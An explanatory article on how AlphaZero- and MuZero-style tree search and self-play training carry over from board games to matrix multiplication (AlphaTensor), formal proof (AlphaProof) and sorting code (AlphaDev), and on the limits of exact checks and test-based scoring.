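# From board games to real-world optimization with AlphaZero- and MuZero-style search agents

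## How AlphaZero and MuZero choose moves, and what a board game gives them

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, the London laboratory that is now Google DeepMind. AlphaZero (December 2017) learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and beat a leading program in each game. MuZero (November 2019) reached the same standard without being given the rules and also learned to play Atari video games. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. Both also combine a neural network with a search that looks ahead before each move.

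Engineers have since applied the same methods, or close relatives of them, to video compression, chip layout, matrix multiplication, sorting code, data-centre scheduling and some physical equipment. Few people worry about what a Go program might do, partly because of how the algorithm works and partly because of Go itself. The reasons that depend on Go no longer apply when engineers move to a new domain, where they redefine the states, the moves and the score, and usually retrain.

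AlphaZero and MuZero developed from AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's two neural networks, a policy network that suggests likely good moves and a value network that predicts the final result from a position. The policy network learned first from human expert games. To judge a position, AlphaGo also played it out to the end with a fast, crude move-picker. In October 2017, the same paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human games and the fast playouts and merged the two networks into one with two outputs. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero is nearly the same program with the parts specific to Go removed.

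### Searching a tree with a network as guide

Given a position s, AlphaZero's network returns a probability for every move and a number v that estimates how the game will end. The network computes both in one pass, without looking ahead, and they are often wrong. AlphaZero improves on them with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation and favours moves that look good or are little explored.

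The tree starts as a single node, the current position. In each simulation, the search picks a move from that position, applies it, picks a reply, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates the new position once. The search then goes back up the path and updates each move's visit count and the average of all the values found beneath that move. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move it plays.

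At every step down the tree, the search computes a score for each available move a and takes the highest:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value from the simulations that have already gone through the move. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken the move, and "total visits" is the sum of those numbers over all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of exploration against the average. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus, which is larger for moves with a high prior and few visits. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rule, in which c rises with the number of visits. With the paper's settings, c starts at 1.25 and reaches only about 1.29 after 800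 visits, so treating it as a constant is a fair simplification.

Suppose c = 1.5 and a position has had 16 visits, 12 to move A and 4 to move B, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. A has the better average, 0.50 against 0.40, but the network's prior was only 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. (The remaining 0.2 is spread over many other moves, each with too small a prior to be selected here.) A scores 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 4/13 ≈ 0.59 and B scores 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 4/5 = 1.12, so the next simulation explores B.

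Suppose that in this example B keeps returning 0.40 and A keeps returning 0.50. The rule then chooses B for 18 simulations in a row before A's score overtakes B's. By then B has 22 visits and A still has 12. A's visit count catches up with B's only after roughly 140 simulations. By 800, A has nearly three quarters of the visits.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average. A move with two visits can have a high average by luck, while a move collects hundreds of visits only if its average holds up. But in the example, a search that stopped after 40 simulations would have played the worse move, because the network's prior still had too much influence on the visit counts. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* makes the general point that visit counts do not guarantee an improvement on the original policy, even when the search has evaluated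 the moves correctly, and that the risk is greatest with few simulations.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) showed that the visit counts approximate the solution to a standard problem, maximizing expected value minus a penalty for straying from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains that the exact solution is the set of probabilities that would give every move the same score under the selection rule. A computer can solve for these probabilities directly instead of waiting for the counts to settle. This is a small improvement in Go, where another simulation takes almost no time, but it matters more in a domain where each simulation is slow.

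Older chess programs used alpha-beta search instead of MCTS. Alpha-beta search assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of the best line up to the top of the tree. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, suggest that it also passes up the largest evaluation errors, whereas the averaging in MCTS tends to cancel them. This, they argue, may be why MCTS combines well with a neural network, whose evaluations are powerful but can contain spurious errors. The argument is plausible, but it covers only errors that vary from one position to the next. If a value network overrates a whole group of similar positions, averaging over them does not remove the error. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the chess program Stockfish. Silver and colleagues explain that it made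 up for this by using its network to concentrate the search on the most promising lines.

### Training the network on the search's results

The search makes the network's choices better, and AlphaZero's training consists of teaching the network to reproduce that improvement. It starts from random weights. The program plays a complete game against itself, running a search at every turn for whichever side is to move, and at the end the rules give a result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. For each position in the game the program stores the search's visit proportions, written π, together with z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

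(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

where the sum runs over all moves. The squared term pulls the predicted result v towards the actual result. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's proportions π. With better priors and better values, the next round of searches is stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate, and so on. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call the search a "powerful policy improvement operator" for this reason. A dose of random noise on the priors at the top of each search keeps the program from settling too early on a few favourite moves.

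The loop needs a great many games. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Across the project, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate self-play games and 64 to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training and then lost none of the 100 games they played. In shogi, it lost eight of 100 games to Elmo, a champion program.

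*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture could handle three such different games, and credits AlphaZero with being the first program to be both general and strong. AlphaZero is general in that the same training procedure works for each game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so skill learned in chess does not carry over to Go. The same is true of every later application that starts training from scratch.

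AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go depends on both its trained network and its search. The full program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The same network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move it considered most probable, without any search. That is close to the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, but more than 2,000 points below the full program.

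### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero uses the rules of the game throughout its search to determine the position that follows each move, the moves that are legal there, and whether the game has ended. MuZero replaces all of this with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts what follows a move.

The model has three parts. The first turns the current observation (a board, or the last 32 frames of an Atari screen) into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and produces the next hidden state and a prediction of any immediate reward. The third does the job of AlphaZero's network, computing move probabilities and a value from a hidden state. MuZero's search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. To look five moves ahead, it applies the second part five times.

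Training does not require MuZero's hidden state to resemble a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues train all three parts together by taking a stretch of real play, running the model forward five steps along the moves actually made, and correcting its predictions of reward, value and policy at each step. The model can leave out anything that does not help with those predictions. This saves effort, but it also means that an engineer cannot look inside the search tree and see which future positions it contains, as one can with AlphaZero.

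DeepMind trained MuZero to play Go with searches lasting about a tenth of a second, then tested it with searches of up to ten seconds. Even in the longer searches, MuZero with its learned model matched AlphaZero, which had a perfect one. On Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the MuZero paper suggests that a less accurate model is the likely cause. MuZero also played the Atari games well when its policy network chose actions without any search. How much the search contributes therefore depends on the domain, and the Go figures above don't show how well a video encoder or a cooling system would work without it.

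Across the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times a human tester's, after subtracting the score from random play. However, it failed completely in some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points, MuZero scored zero and the human scored 4,753.

MuZero was motivated by the fact that in the real world "no-one gives us a rulebook", as David Silver, one of the project's leaders, says in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*. MuZero plans without being given the rules, but it trained by acting in real games, including billions of frames of Atari, and this required software that enforced the rules and awarded points. It also received the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board. Most real-world problems don't come with an emulator that runs fast and restarts on request. The 2019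 version also assumed that a given move in a given state always has the same result, and it did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

### Self-play and single-player search

In self-play, one network plays both sides, so the opponent improves exactly as fast as the player. This keeps games close and their results informative, from the first random moves to superhuman play. Self-play also exposes recurring mistakes. If the network overrates an attack, for example, the other side can learn the refutation, and the attack starts losing.

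Most practical problems have no opponent. In single-player search, each move is a step in building something or running a process, and the search looks for the sequence with the highest total reward. Given a correct model and unlimited simulations, MCTS converges on the best possible policy for one player, just as it converges on best play by both sides in a two-player game. But single-player tasks lack some of what self-play provides, including a fixed scale for rewards. A win is always worth 1, whereas a reward in points or milliseconds can have any size, and if Q is much larger than the exploration bonus, the selection rule explores too little. MuZero therefore rescales values using the lowest and highest found so far in the current search. In long tasks such as Atari, where an episode can last half an hour, MuZero learns a position's value before the episode ends by adding ten steps of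 actual reward to its own search's estimate of the rest.

No similar fix exists for the missing opponent. When a single-player search finds an odd way to score highly, no opponent tries to refute it, and if the score contains a mistake, searching more makes that mistake easier to find.

### Four properties of a board game

Chess, shogi and Go suit this machinery for reasons that are easy to take for granted, and four of them bear on safety.

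AlphaZero chooses from a fixed list of moves, called its action space. In Go the list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board plus a pass. In chess the network's output covers 4,672 conceivable moves and in shogi 11,259, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. Training cannot add moves to the list, so any strategy the program discovers in Go has to be a series of ordinary Go moves.

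The rules of a board game also provide a complete simulator. They determine exactly what follows each move and take almost no computation to apply, and the board shows everything there is to know about the position. A line of play that works in AlphaZero's search is therefore also available in the actual game, though the opponent may respond differently. Because the simulated game matches the real one, a strategy can't exploit simulator errors or fail because of them. MuZero does without this exact match in its search, but DeepMind's experiments kept it for training.

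A board game also provides an exact score. The rules determine who won, and winning is what the designers wanted. Elsewhere, engineers often have to optimize a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result people want. Even in board games, DeepMind had to settle some scoring details by convention. AlphaZero's training counted a chess or shogi game as a draw if it ran past a maximum length, and scored overlong Go games with a standard set of counting rules. These choices are small, but they can affect what the system learns because it trains on the score as written.

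Finally, a move has no effect outside the game. The position is data in a computer's memory, a blunder affects only one game, and the next game starts from an empty board. The program has essentially no actuator, a channel through which its outputs change something beyond its own computation. This is because of how people use Go programs, not because of the algorithm. AlphaZero's search returns the number of a move, and it would compute the same number in the same way if other software used that number to open a valve.

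A problem in another domain may keep some of the four and lack the others. For example, its solutions may be scored exactly but require choosing from a huge number of moves, or it may have a modest number of moves but only an approximate simulator.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's overview *AlphaZero and MuZero* describes games as "only ever a proof of principle". Later systems differ considerably in how much of AlphaZero they keep, and one of the best known, AlphaChip, does not use tree search.

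| Year | System and task | Where the score comes from | Relation to AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlphaGo: Go | Rules of the game | Forerunner, with MCTS and two networks; learned first from human games |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: Go, then chess and shogi | Rules of the game | The full self-play loop |
| 2019 | MuZero: board games and Atari | Rules, or points in the video game | Same loop, with a learned dynamics model |
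| 2021 | AlphaChip: chip floorplanning | A proxy cost | Trained policy network, no tree search |
| 2022 | MuZero-RC: video compression | Comparison with past performance | MuZero's loop, one player |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication | An exact check | AlphaZero's loop, one player |
| 2023 | AlphaDev: sorting code | Tests and measured speed | AlphaZero's loop, one player |
| 2024 | AlphaProof: mathematical proof | A formal proof checker | AlphaZero's training and search, joined to a language model |
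| 2025 | AlphaEvolve: algorithm discovery | Automatic evaluation of the code | Language models propose programs; no MCTS |

Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that the company had applied AlphaZero to circuit design and, in experimental trials, to Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It does not explain how much of the original search either project used, and the name AlphaZero alone is little evidence of that.

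Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wrote *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. He calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. He describes AlphaEvolve only as similar to AlphaGo, in that it explores possible computer code as AlphaGo explored possible moves. As of March 2026, the company was testing AlphaEvolve on problems ranging from data-centre optimization to quantum computing.

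## Matrix multiplication, scored by an exact check

In October 2022, DeepMind applied AlphaZero's method to the mathematical problem of finding ways to multiply two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, AlphaTensor, which searches for such methods by playing a single-player game. Phones, weather models and neural networks all multiply matrices constantly, so even a small reduction is useful.

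Finding matrix multiplication algorithms has most of the features that made Go convenient. The simulator is complete, the score is exact, and the output is a list of coefficients. However, each step has far more possible moves than in Go.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The method taught in school for multiplying two 2×2 matrices needs eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven.

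| School method | Strassen's seven products | Strassen's results |
|---|---|---|
| c1 = a1·b1 + a2·b3 | m1 = (a1 + a4)(b1 + b4) | c1 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 |
| c2 = a1·b2 + a2·b4 | m2 = (a3 + a4)·b1 | c2 = m3 + m5 |
| c3 = a3·b1 + a4·b3 | m3 = a1·(b2 − b4) | c3 = m2 + m4 |
| c4 = a3·b2 + a4·b4 | m4 = a4·(b3 − b1) | c4 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6 |
| | m5 = (a1 + a2)·b4 | |
| | m6 = (a3 − a1)(b1 + b2) | |
| | m7 = (a2 − a4)(b3 + b4) | |

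c2 is the easiest entry to verify. Adding m3 and m5 gives a1·b2 − a1·b4 + a1·b4 + a2·b4. The two middle terms cancel, leaving the school formula, a1·b2 + a2·b4.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the school method uses four, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. It saves work on large matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of a bigger matrix, and multiplying two big blocks takes far more work than adding them. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, but the formulas still hold for blocks because they always keep the a-factor on the left and the b-factor on the right. Applied to blocks within blocks, the method multiplies two N×N matrices in a time that grows roughly as N^2.81 instead of N^3. For 4×4 matrices, two levels of Strassen take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

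### The game

AlphaTensor's board is a three-dimensional tensor, which is an array of numbers. For 2×2 matrices it is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for every combination of an a-entry, a b-entry and a c-entry. A cell holds 1 if the product of its a-entry and b-entry is one of the terms added to get its c-entry, and 0 otherwise. The cube starts with eight 1s, one for each product in the school method.

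Each move represents one multiplication. The player picks three lists of coefficients: u determines how to combine the a-entries, v how to combine the b-entries, and w which results receive the product and with what sign. The program then subtracts the product of the corresponding u, v and w coefficients from each cell of the cube. Mathematicians call an array of such products a rank-one term. The game ends when every cell is zero, and the number of moves equals the number of multiplications.

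In the school method, each move clears a single 1, so the game takes eight moves. Strassen's first product, m1, combines two a-entries with two b-entries and is used in two results, so playing it changes eight cells. Two of them go from 1 to 0, but the other six go from 0 to −1, leaving the cube with twelve non-zero cells instead of eight. Starting with any of the other six products also adds non-zero cells. A program that judged positions only by the number of non-zero cells would never start with one of Strassen's products, which is why a value estimate and some look-ahead are useful here.

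Reaching zero proves that the algorithm is correct. The cube records how much of each a·b product ends up in each result, which is all that determines a formula of this kind. If all 64 cells are right, the formula works for every pair of 2×2 matrices. For 4×4 matrices, a computer can check all 4,096 cells almost instantly. The check doesn't multiply any sample matrices. It is an exact checker, a procedure that accepts an answer only if it is correct for every input.

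The reward is −1 for each move, so a finished game scores minus the number of multiplications. If the player runs out of moves, it receives a further penalty based on an upper bound on the number of moves needed to clear the remaining cube. Fawzi and colleagues chose this penalty so that the player never gains by running out of moves.

### Where AlphaTensor departs from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network assigns a probability to every move, but AlphaTensor has too many possible moves for that. For 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 coefficients, and if each can be any whole number from −2 to 2, there are about 3.6 × 10^33 moves. Most of the interesting cases have more than 10^12, compared with 362 in Go. AlphaTensor's network therefore generates a move piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence. The search considers only a sample of these moves at each position, so it can't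 try a move that the network doesn't propose. The rest of the MCTS procedure is nearly unchanged, with a move's frequency in the sample replacing its prior.

Good proposals matter all the more, and self-play from random weights would be a slow way to get them. Although decomposing a tensor is hard, it is easy to make one with a known decomposition by adding up random rank-one terms. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million such tensors and trained the network to imitate the known decompositions while it also learned from its own games. Random tensors look different from the ones that represent matrix multiplication, yet combining the two kinds of training worked much better than either alone.

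AlphaTensor also plays the same problem in many different bases. A change of basis turns the starting cube into a different cube that needs the same number of terms, and any solution for the new cube converts back into a solution for the original. The program used about 100,000 random changes of basis. It needed to succeed in only one, and the variety kept it from playing the same game repeatedly.

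AlphaTensor also differs from AlphaZero in its value estimate, which is the average of roughly the best quarter of the final scores its network predicts, rather than an average over all possible outcomes. Fawzi and colleagues argue that this risk-seeking estimate is justified because each move's effect is certain and only the best game matters. Failed attempts here use only computing time, and the same reasoning would not carry over to a system whose failed attempts damage something.

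Unlike AlphaZero, which had a separate network for each game, a single AlphaTensor network handled all matrix sizes up to 5×5. Sharing what it learned across sizes improved its results. Training took a week, with 1,600 processes playing games and 64 cores on Google's chips updating the network.

### What it found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in over 50 years. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert it to ordinary arithmetic by giving each 1 a plus or minus sign, but a logic solver proved that no choice of signs works. For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49.

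In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's clearest gain was in multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix. The school method needs 100 multiplications, the best earlier method needed 80, and AlphaTensor found one that needs 76. Fawzi and colleagues combined its small algorithms into larger ones and improved the records for more than 70 matrix sizes up to 12×12.

The program also found at least 14,235 ways to multiply 4×4 matrices using 49 multiplications. None is a rewritten form of another or of two-level Strassen, the only such method mathematicians knew before.

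AlphaTensor also looked for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. It found methods for sizes 3 to 6. The researchers noticed a pattern in these methods, extended it to every size and proved that it holds. The general method uses about half as many multiplications as the best earlier one. The game's check covered only the sizes AlphaTensor had played, so the general result depends on the researchers' proof.

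### Rewarding measured speed

The number of multiplications is only a rough guide to how long a computer will take, so Fawzi and colleagues trained a variant that received an extra reward for speed. Whenever the program completed a correct algorithm, they compiled it, timed it on the target chip and subtracted a multiple of the running time from the score. Each timing run multiplied 8,192 × 8,192 matrices cut into 16 blocks. Only correct algorithms were timed, so the program could not trade correctness for speed.

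They did this for two chips, an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a Google TPU v2. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), reports that the new algorithms ran 10–20% faster than the usual ones on the same hardware. They were also faster than two-level Strassen, although they used the same number of multiplications and more additions. The compiler could merge these particular additions into fewer steps, which the program had learned from the timings alone.

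The gains carried over to larger matrices than the one used in training, but an algorithm tuned for one chip performed less well on the other. Both algorithms remained correct everywhere because their correctness follows from algebra. Their speed depended on the hardware and compiler, and the reward for each algorithm had measured only its speed on one chip with one compiler.

### Does game-derived search still lead?

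A simpler method, flip-graph search, has since set many of the records. It uses no neural network. It starts from a correct algorithm, such as the school method, and rewrites it at random in ways that keep it correct. The basic rewrite, a flip, applies to two products that share a factor. It works like replacing b·c + b′·c′ with b·(c + c′) + (b′ − b)·c′, which has the same value. After many flips, a factor sometimes becomes zero, which eliminates its product and saves one multiplication. When the search gets stuck, it can add a multiplication and then try to reduce the number of multiplications again.

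AlphaTensor starts with an incomplete algorithm and can confirm that it is correct only when the cube reaches zero. In a flip graph, as *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) points out, every algorithm the search visits is valid. The search spends no effort on failed attempts, and each step takes so little computation that the search can explore without a fixed direction.

Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, ran over a billion such steps a second on one Nvidia H200 graphics processor. Starting from the school method's 64 multiplications, their program reached AlphaTensor's 47 in all ten runs, taking 40 seconds on average. AlphaTensor trained for a week, but the comparison somewhat favors the newer method, because AlphaTensor was learning many matrix sizes at once on older chips, and Medley and colleagues knew that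 47 was possible. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that the problem needed a neural network.

| Problem | AlphaTensor (2022) | Best result since |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4, modulo 2 | 47 | 47, still the record according to Medley and colleagues |
| 5×5, modulo 2 | 96 | 93, by flip-graph search |
| 4×5 by 5×5, modulo 2 | 76 | 73, by flip-graph search |
| 4×4, complex numbers | 49 | 48, by AlphaEvolve |
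| 4×4, rational numbers | 49 | 48, by Dumas and Pernet |

AlphaEvolve's language models proposed programs that search for matrix multiplication methods. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14. Its 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices used complex numbers. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) transformed it into an equivalent method that uses ordinary fractions.

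Two methods with 48 multiplications were claimed before AlphaEvolve's. Shmuel Winograd found one decades earlier, but it relies on swapping the order of factors, so it does not work on blocks and cannot speed up large matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention another, which requires complex numbers (*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, 2026).

AlphaTensor could not have found the AlphaEvolve method or its rational version in their published form, because in ordinary arithmetic it used only whole-number coefficients. This restriction made the game playable and the answers exact, but it also excluded some good algorithms. Fawzi and colleagues had already named the need to fix the coefficients in advance as a limitation.

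Since then, progress has come from combining methods. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) linked the flip graphs for different matrix sizes and improved the bounds for about thirty sizes. Perminov (2026), in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product*, improved the bounds for 207 sizes using a laptop and a desktop computer. Most of these improvements came from an algebraic technique for building large algorithms out of small ones, and only about a tenth came directly from flip-graph search.

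For 7×7 matrices modulo 2, Medley and colleagues cut the record from 248 multiplications to 245. They published the algorithm with a program that verifies it, so anyone can check the result. For this reason, it matters little that they did not record the settings, random seeds or running time of the search that found it, though this would be a serious gap in most experimental work.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to the more theoretical question of how fast the amount of computation must grow as matrices become arbitrarily large. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. A conventional optimizer the researchers designed achieved about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to it achieved the rest. The search could be heuristic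 because an existing theorem turns any valid solution of the optimization problem into a proven bound. The result has no practical use at present because the methods behind such exponents do not give algorithms that anyone would run.

The tensor game has also been used in quantum computing. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the program to reduce the number of T gates in a circuit, the operations that take the most resources on a quantum computer that corrects its own errors. This task can also be written as taking a tensor apart. The adapted program, AlphaTensor-Quantum, beat earlier methods on a set of arithmetic circuits and matched the best human designs for calculations used in Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers. Its score counts only T gates, so two circuits with the same score can still differ in how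 many other gates they need.

### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Matrix multiplication is unusual because its check is simple arithmetic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, uses a much more general exact checker, the Lean kernel. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel is a small program that verifies every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms.

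AlphaProof treats proving as a game. The position is the list of unproved goals and the facts available for each. A move is a line of Lean code, called a tactic, that settles a goal or replaces it with other goals. A language model suggests tactics, and a tree search in the style of AlphaZero explores where they lead. AlphaProof wins when no goals are left. If a tactic splits a goal into three parts, all three must be proved, whereas a chess player choosing a move needs only one good option.

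A second language model translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean to give the system enough to practise on. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but this did limited harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can practise proving or disproving, and Lean can still reliably check the result.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. On difficult problems, it generated variations of the problem and trained on them before returning to the original. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, because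 a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem.

### What an exact check guarantees

An exact checker prevents a search from scoring well with an incorrect answer, however it found that answer, provided that the checking program itself has no errors. People can therefore use an algorithm that AlphaTensor found without understanding or trusting its network. More search also doesn't make the answers less reliable, an advantage that few related systems share.

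The guarantee covers exactly the statement that the checker tests, and several things that people care about lie outside it.

The check ignores rounding error. It assumes exact arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers to a limited precision, so two algorithms that are mathematically equivalent can give different answers when run. Fawzi and colleagues measured this for their 49-multiplication methods with a stability factor, where a lower number means a tighter limit on the error. Two-level Strassen has a factor of 144, and AlphaTensor's methods ranged from 136 to 1,046. All of them had passed the check, and the reward did not favour methods with lower factors.

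The 48-multiplication methods have the same weakness. Using the most common type of error analysis, Dumas and colleagues found that the worst-case error for n×n matrices grows roughly as n^3.59 with Strassen's method, but as n^4.09 with the first rational version of the 48-multiplication method. They then searched equivalent versions and found one that reduces this to n^3.61. In a different type of analysis, and in their experiments with random matrices, the new version was more accurate than the earlier fast methods they tested, but it also needs more additions. All of these algorithms are correct in exact arithmetic, but an engineer choosing between them has to weigh accuracy against the amount of computation.

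The check also doesn't measure usefulness. An algorithm with fewer multiplications can run more slowly if it needs many more additions or moves data inefficiently. Perminov complains that algorithms found by AI systems often contain large whole numbers, fractions or complex numbers, which add work on real hardware. For 84 sizes, he found replacements that use only −1, 0 and 1. The timed version of AlphaTensor was an attempt to reward usefulness directly, so that part of its score could not be exact.

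The formal statement may also differ from the intended one. Lean's counting numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. A careless translation of "find every n for which n − 5 = 0" then has six correct answers, from 0 to 5, and the kernel will accept a proof of that. Contradictory assumptions are worse because any statement can be proved from them. The kernel has no access to the original problem, so only a reader who understands that problem can catch such mistakes.

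A result can also be misdescribed after it passes the check. AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method with complex coefficients, and Dumas and Pernet produced the version without them. The *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credit AlphaEvolve with a method that works for real as well as complex numbers.

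## Sorting code, scored by tests and measured speed

Most computer programs have no equivalent of AlphaTensor's algebraic check, so people usually test them by running them on examples. AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced in June 2023, searches for short programs and scores them on such tests, with an extra reward for being short or fast. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, applied it mainly to routines that sort three, four or five numbers. Software sorts a long list by splitting it into smaller and smaller pieces and using one of these routines on the smallest, so computers run these routines an enormous number of times.

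### Building a program one instruction at a time

AlphaDev writes in assembly language, where each line is a single instruction to the processor. Sorting needs only a few kinds of instruction, which copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. Some programs also need instructions that jump to another line. The numbers are stored in memory or in registers, a small set of storage slots inside the processor.

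The game starts with an empty program, and each move appends an instruction. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after it has run on a set of test inputs, so the network doesn't have to infer what the instructions do from the text alone. The score combines correctness on the test inputs with either the program's length or its measured running time. The search is AlphaZero's MCTS with one player, and it simulates moves exactly by running the instructions.

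The sorting game has far fewer possible moves than AlphaTensor's. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) uses a simplified version of the three-number task with only 64 possible instructions at each step. The game is still difficult because one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program. Mankowitz and colleagues wrote rules that exclude pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row. Training took at most two days, with up to 512 processes playing games.

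### The swap move

The best earlier routines were sorting networks, which sort numbers one pair at a time, in a fixed sequence. Ordering one pair takes four instructions: a copy to a spare register, a comparison and two conditional copies. Three numbers need three such steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the numbers from memory and storing them again takes another six, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions.

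Suppose the numbers are A, B and C.

1. The first step orders B and C. Call the results *low* and *high*.
2. The second step orders A and *high*. The larger of the two is the largest number overall. Call the smaller one *t*.
3. The third step orders *t* and *low*, which gives the smallest number and the middle one.

At the start of the third step, the standard program copies *t* into the register for the smallest number, then replaces it with *low* if *low* is no larger. AlphaDev's program omits the copy, so the register still holds A. This looks like a mistake because *t* is not always equal to A.

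It works because the first step ensures that *low* is no larger than *high*. If *low* is no larger than *t*, it replaces whatever is in the register, so a wrong value there does no harm. If *t* is smaller than *low*, it can't be *high*, so it must be A, which is already in the register. With 3, 1, 2, for example, the register holds 3 when *t* is 2, but *low* is 1 and replaces it. With 1, 3, 2, the register already holds 1, the smallest value.

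Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move. A similar trick, the copy move, saves an instruction in a routine for eight numbers. AlphaDev's program for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, compared with 46 for the best sorting network. For four numbers, it only matched the existing 28. A two-week exhaustive search by Ullrich and Hack later found no shorter four-number program in their simplified setting.

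### When passing the tests is a proof

These sorting routines only compare and copy numbers, with no constants or arithmetic, so they treat 5, 9, 7 the same way as 1, 3, 2. A routine that sorts every ordering correctly therefore sorts every input correctly. Three numbers have 13 orderings: six with all numbers different, six with two equal, and one with all three equal. Testing all 13 shows for certain whether a three-number routine is correct, which is the same kind of guarantee that AlphaTensor's cube provides.

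| Task | Tests | AlphaDev's shortest program | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort three numbers | All 13 orderings | 17 instructions | 18 |
| Sort four numbers | All 75 orderings | 28 | 28 |
| Sort five numbers | All 541 orderings | 42 | 46 |
| Decode a VarInt | 80 chosen inputs | 27 | 31 |

Smaller sets of tests can miss errors. Ullrich and Hack leave out ties and argue that the six remaining orderings of three numbers are enough. But a program that fills a register only when one number is greater or less than another could pass those six tests and fail when the numbers are equal. Their published three-number routine does handle ties correctly. They also gave a general-purpose solver only some of the orderings of four numbers, and the programs it produced passed those tests but were all incorrect.

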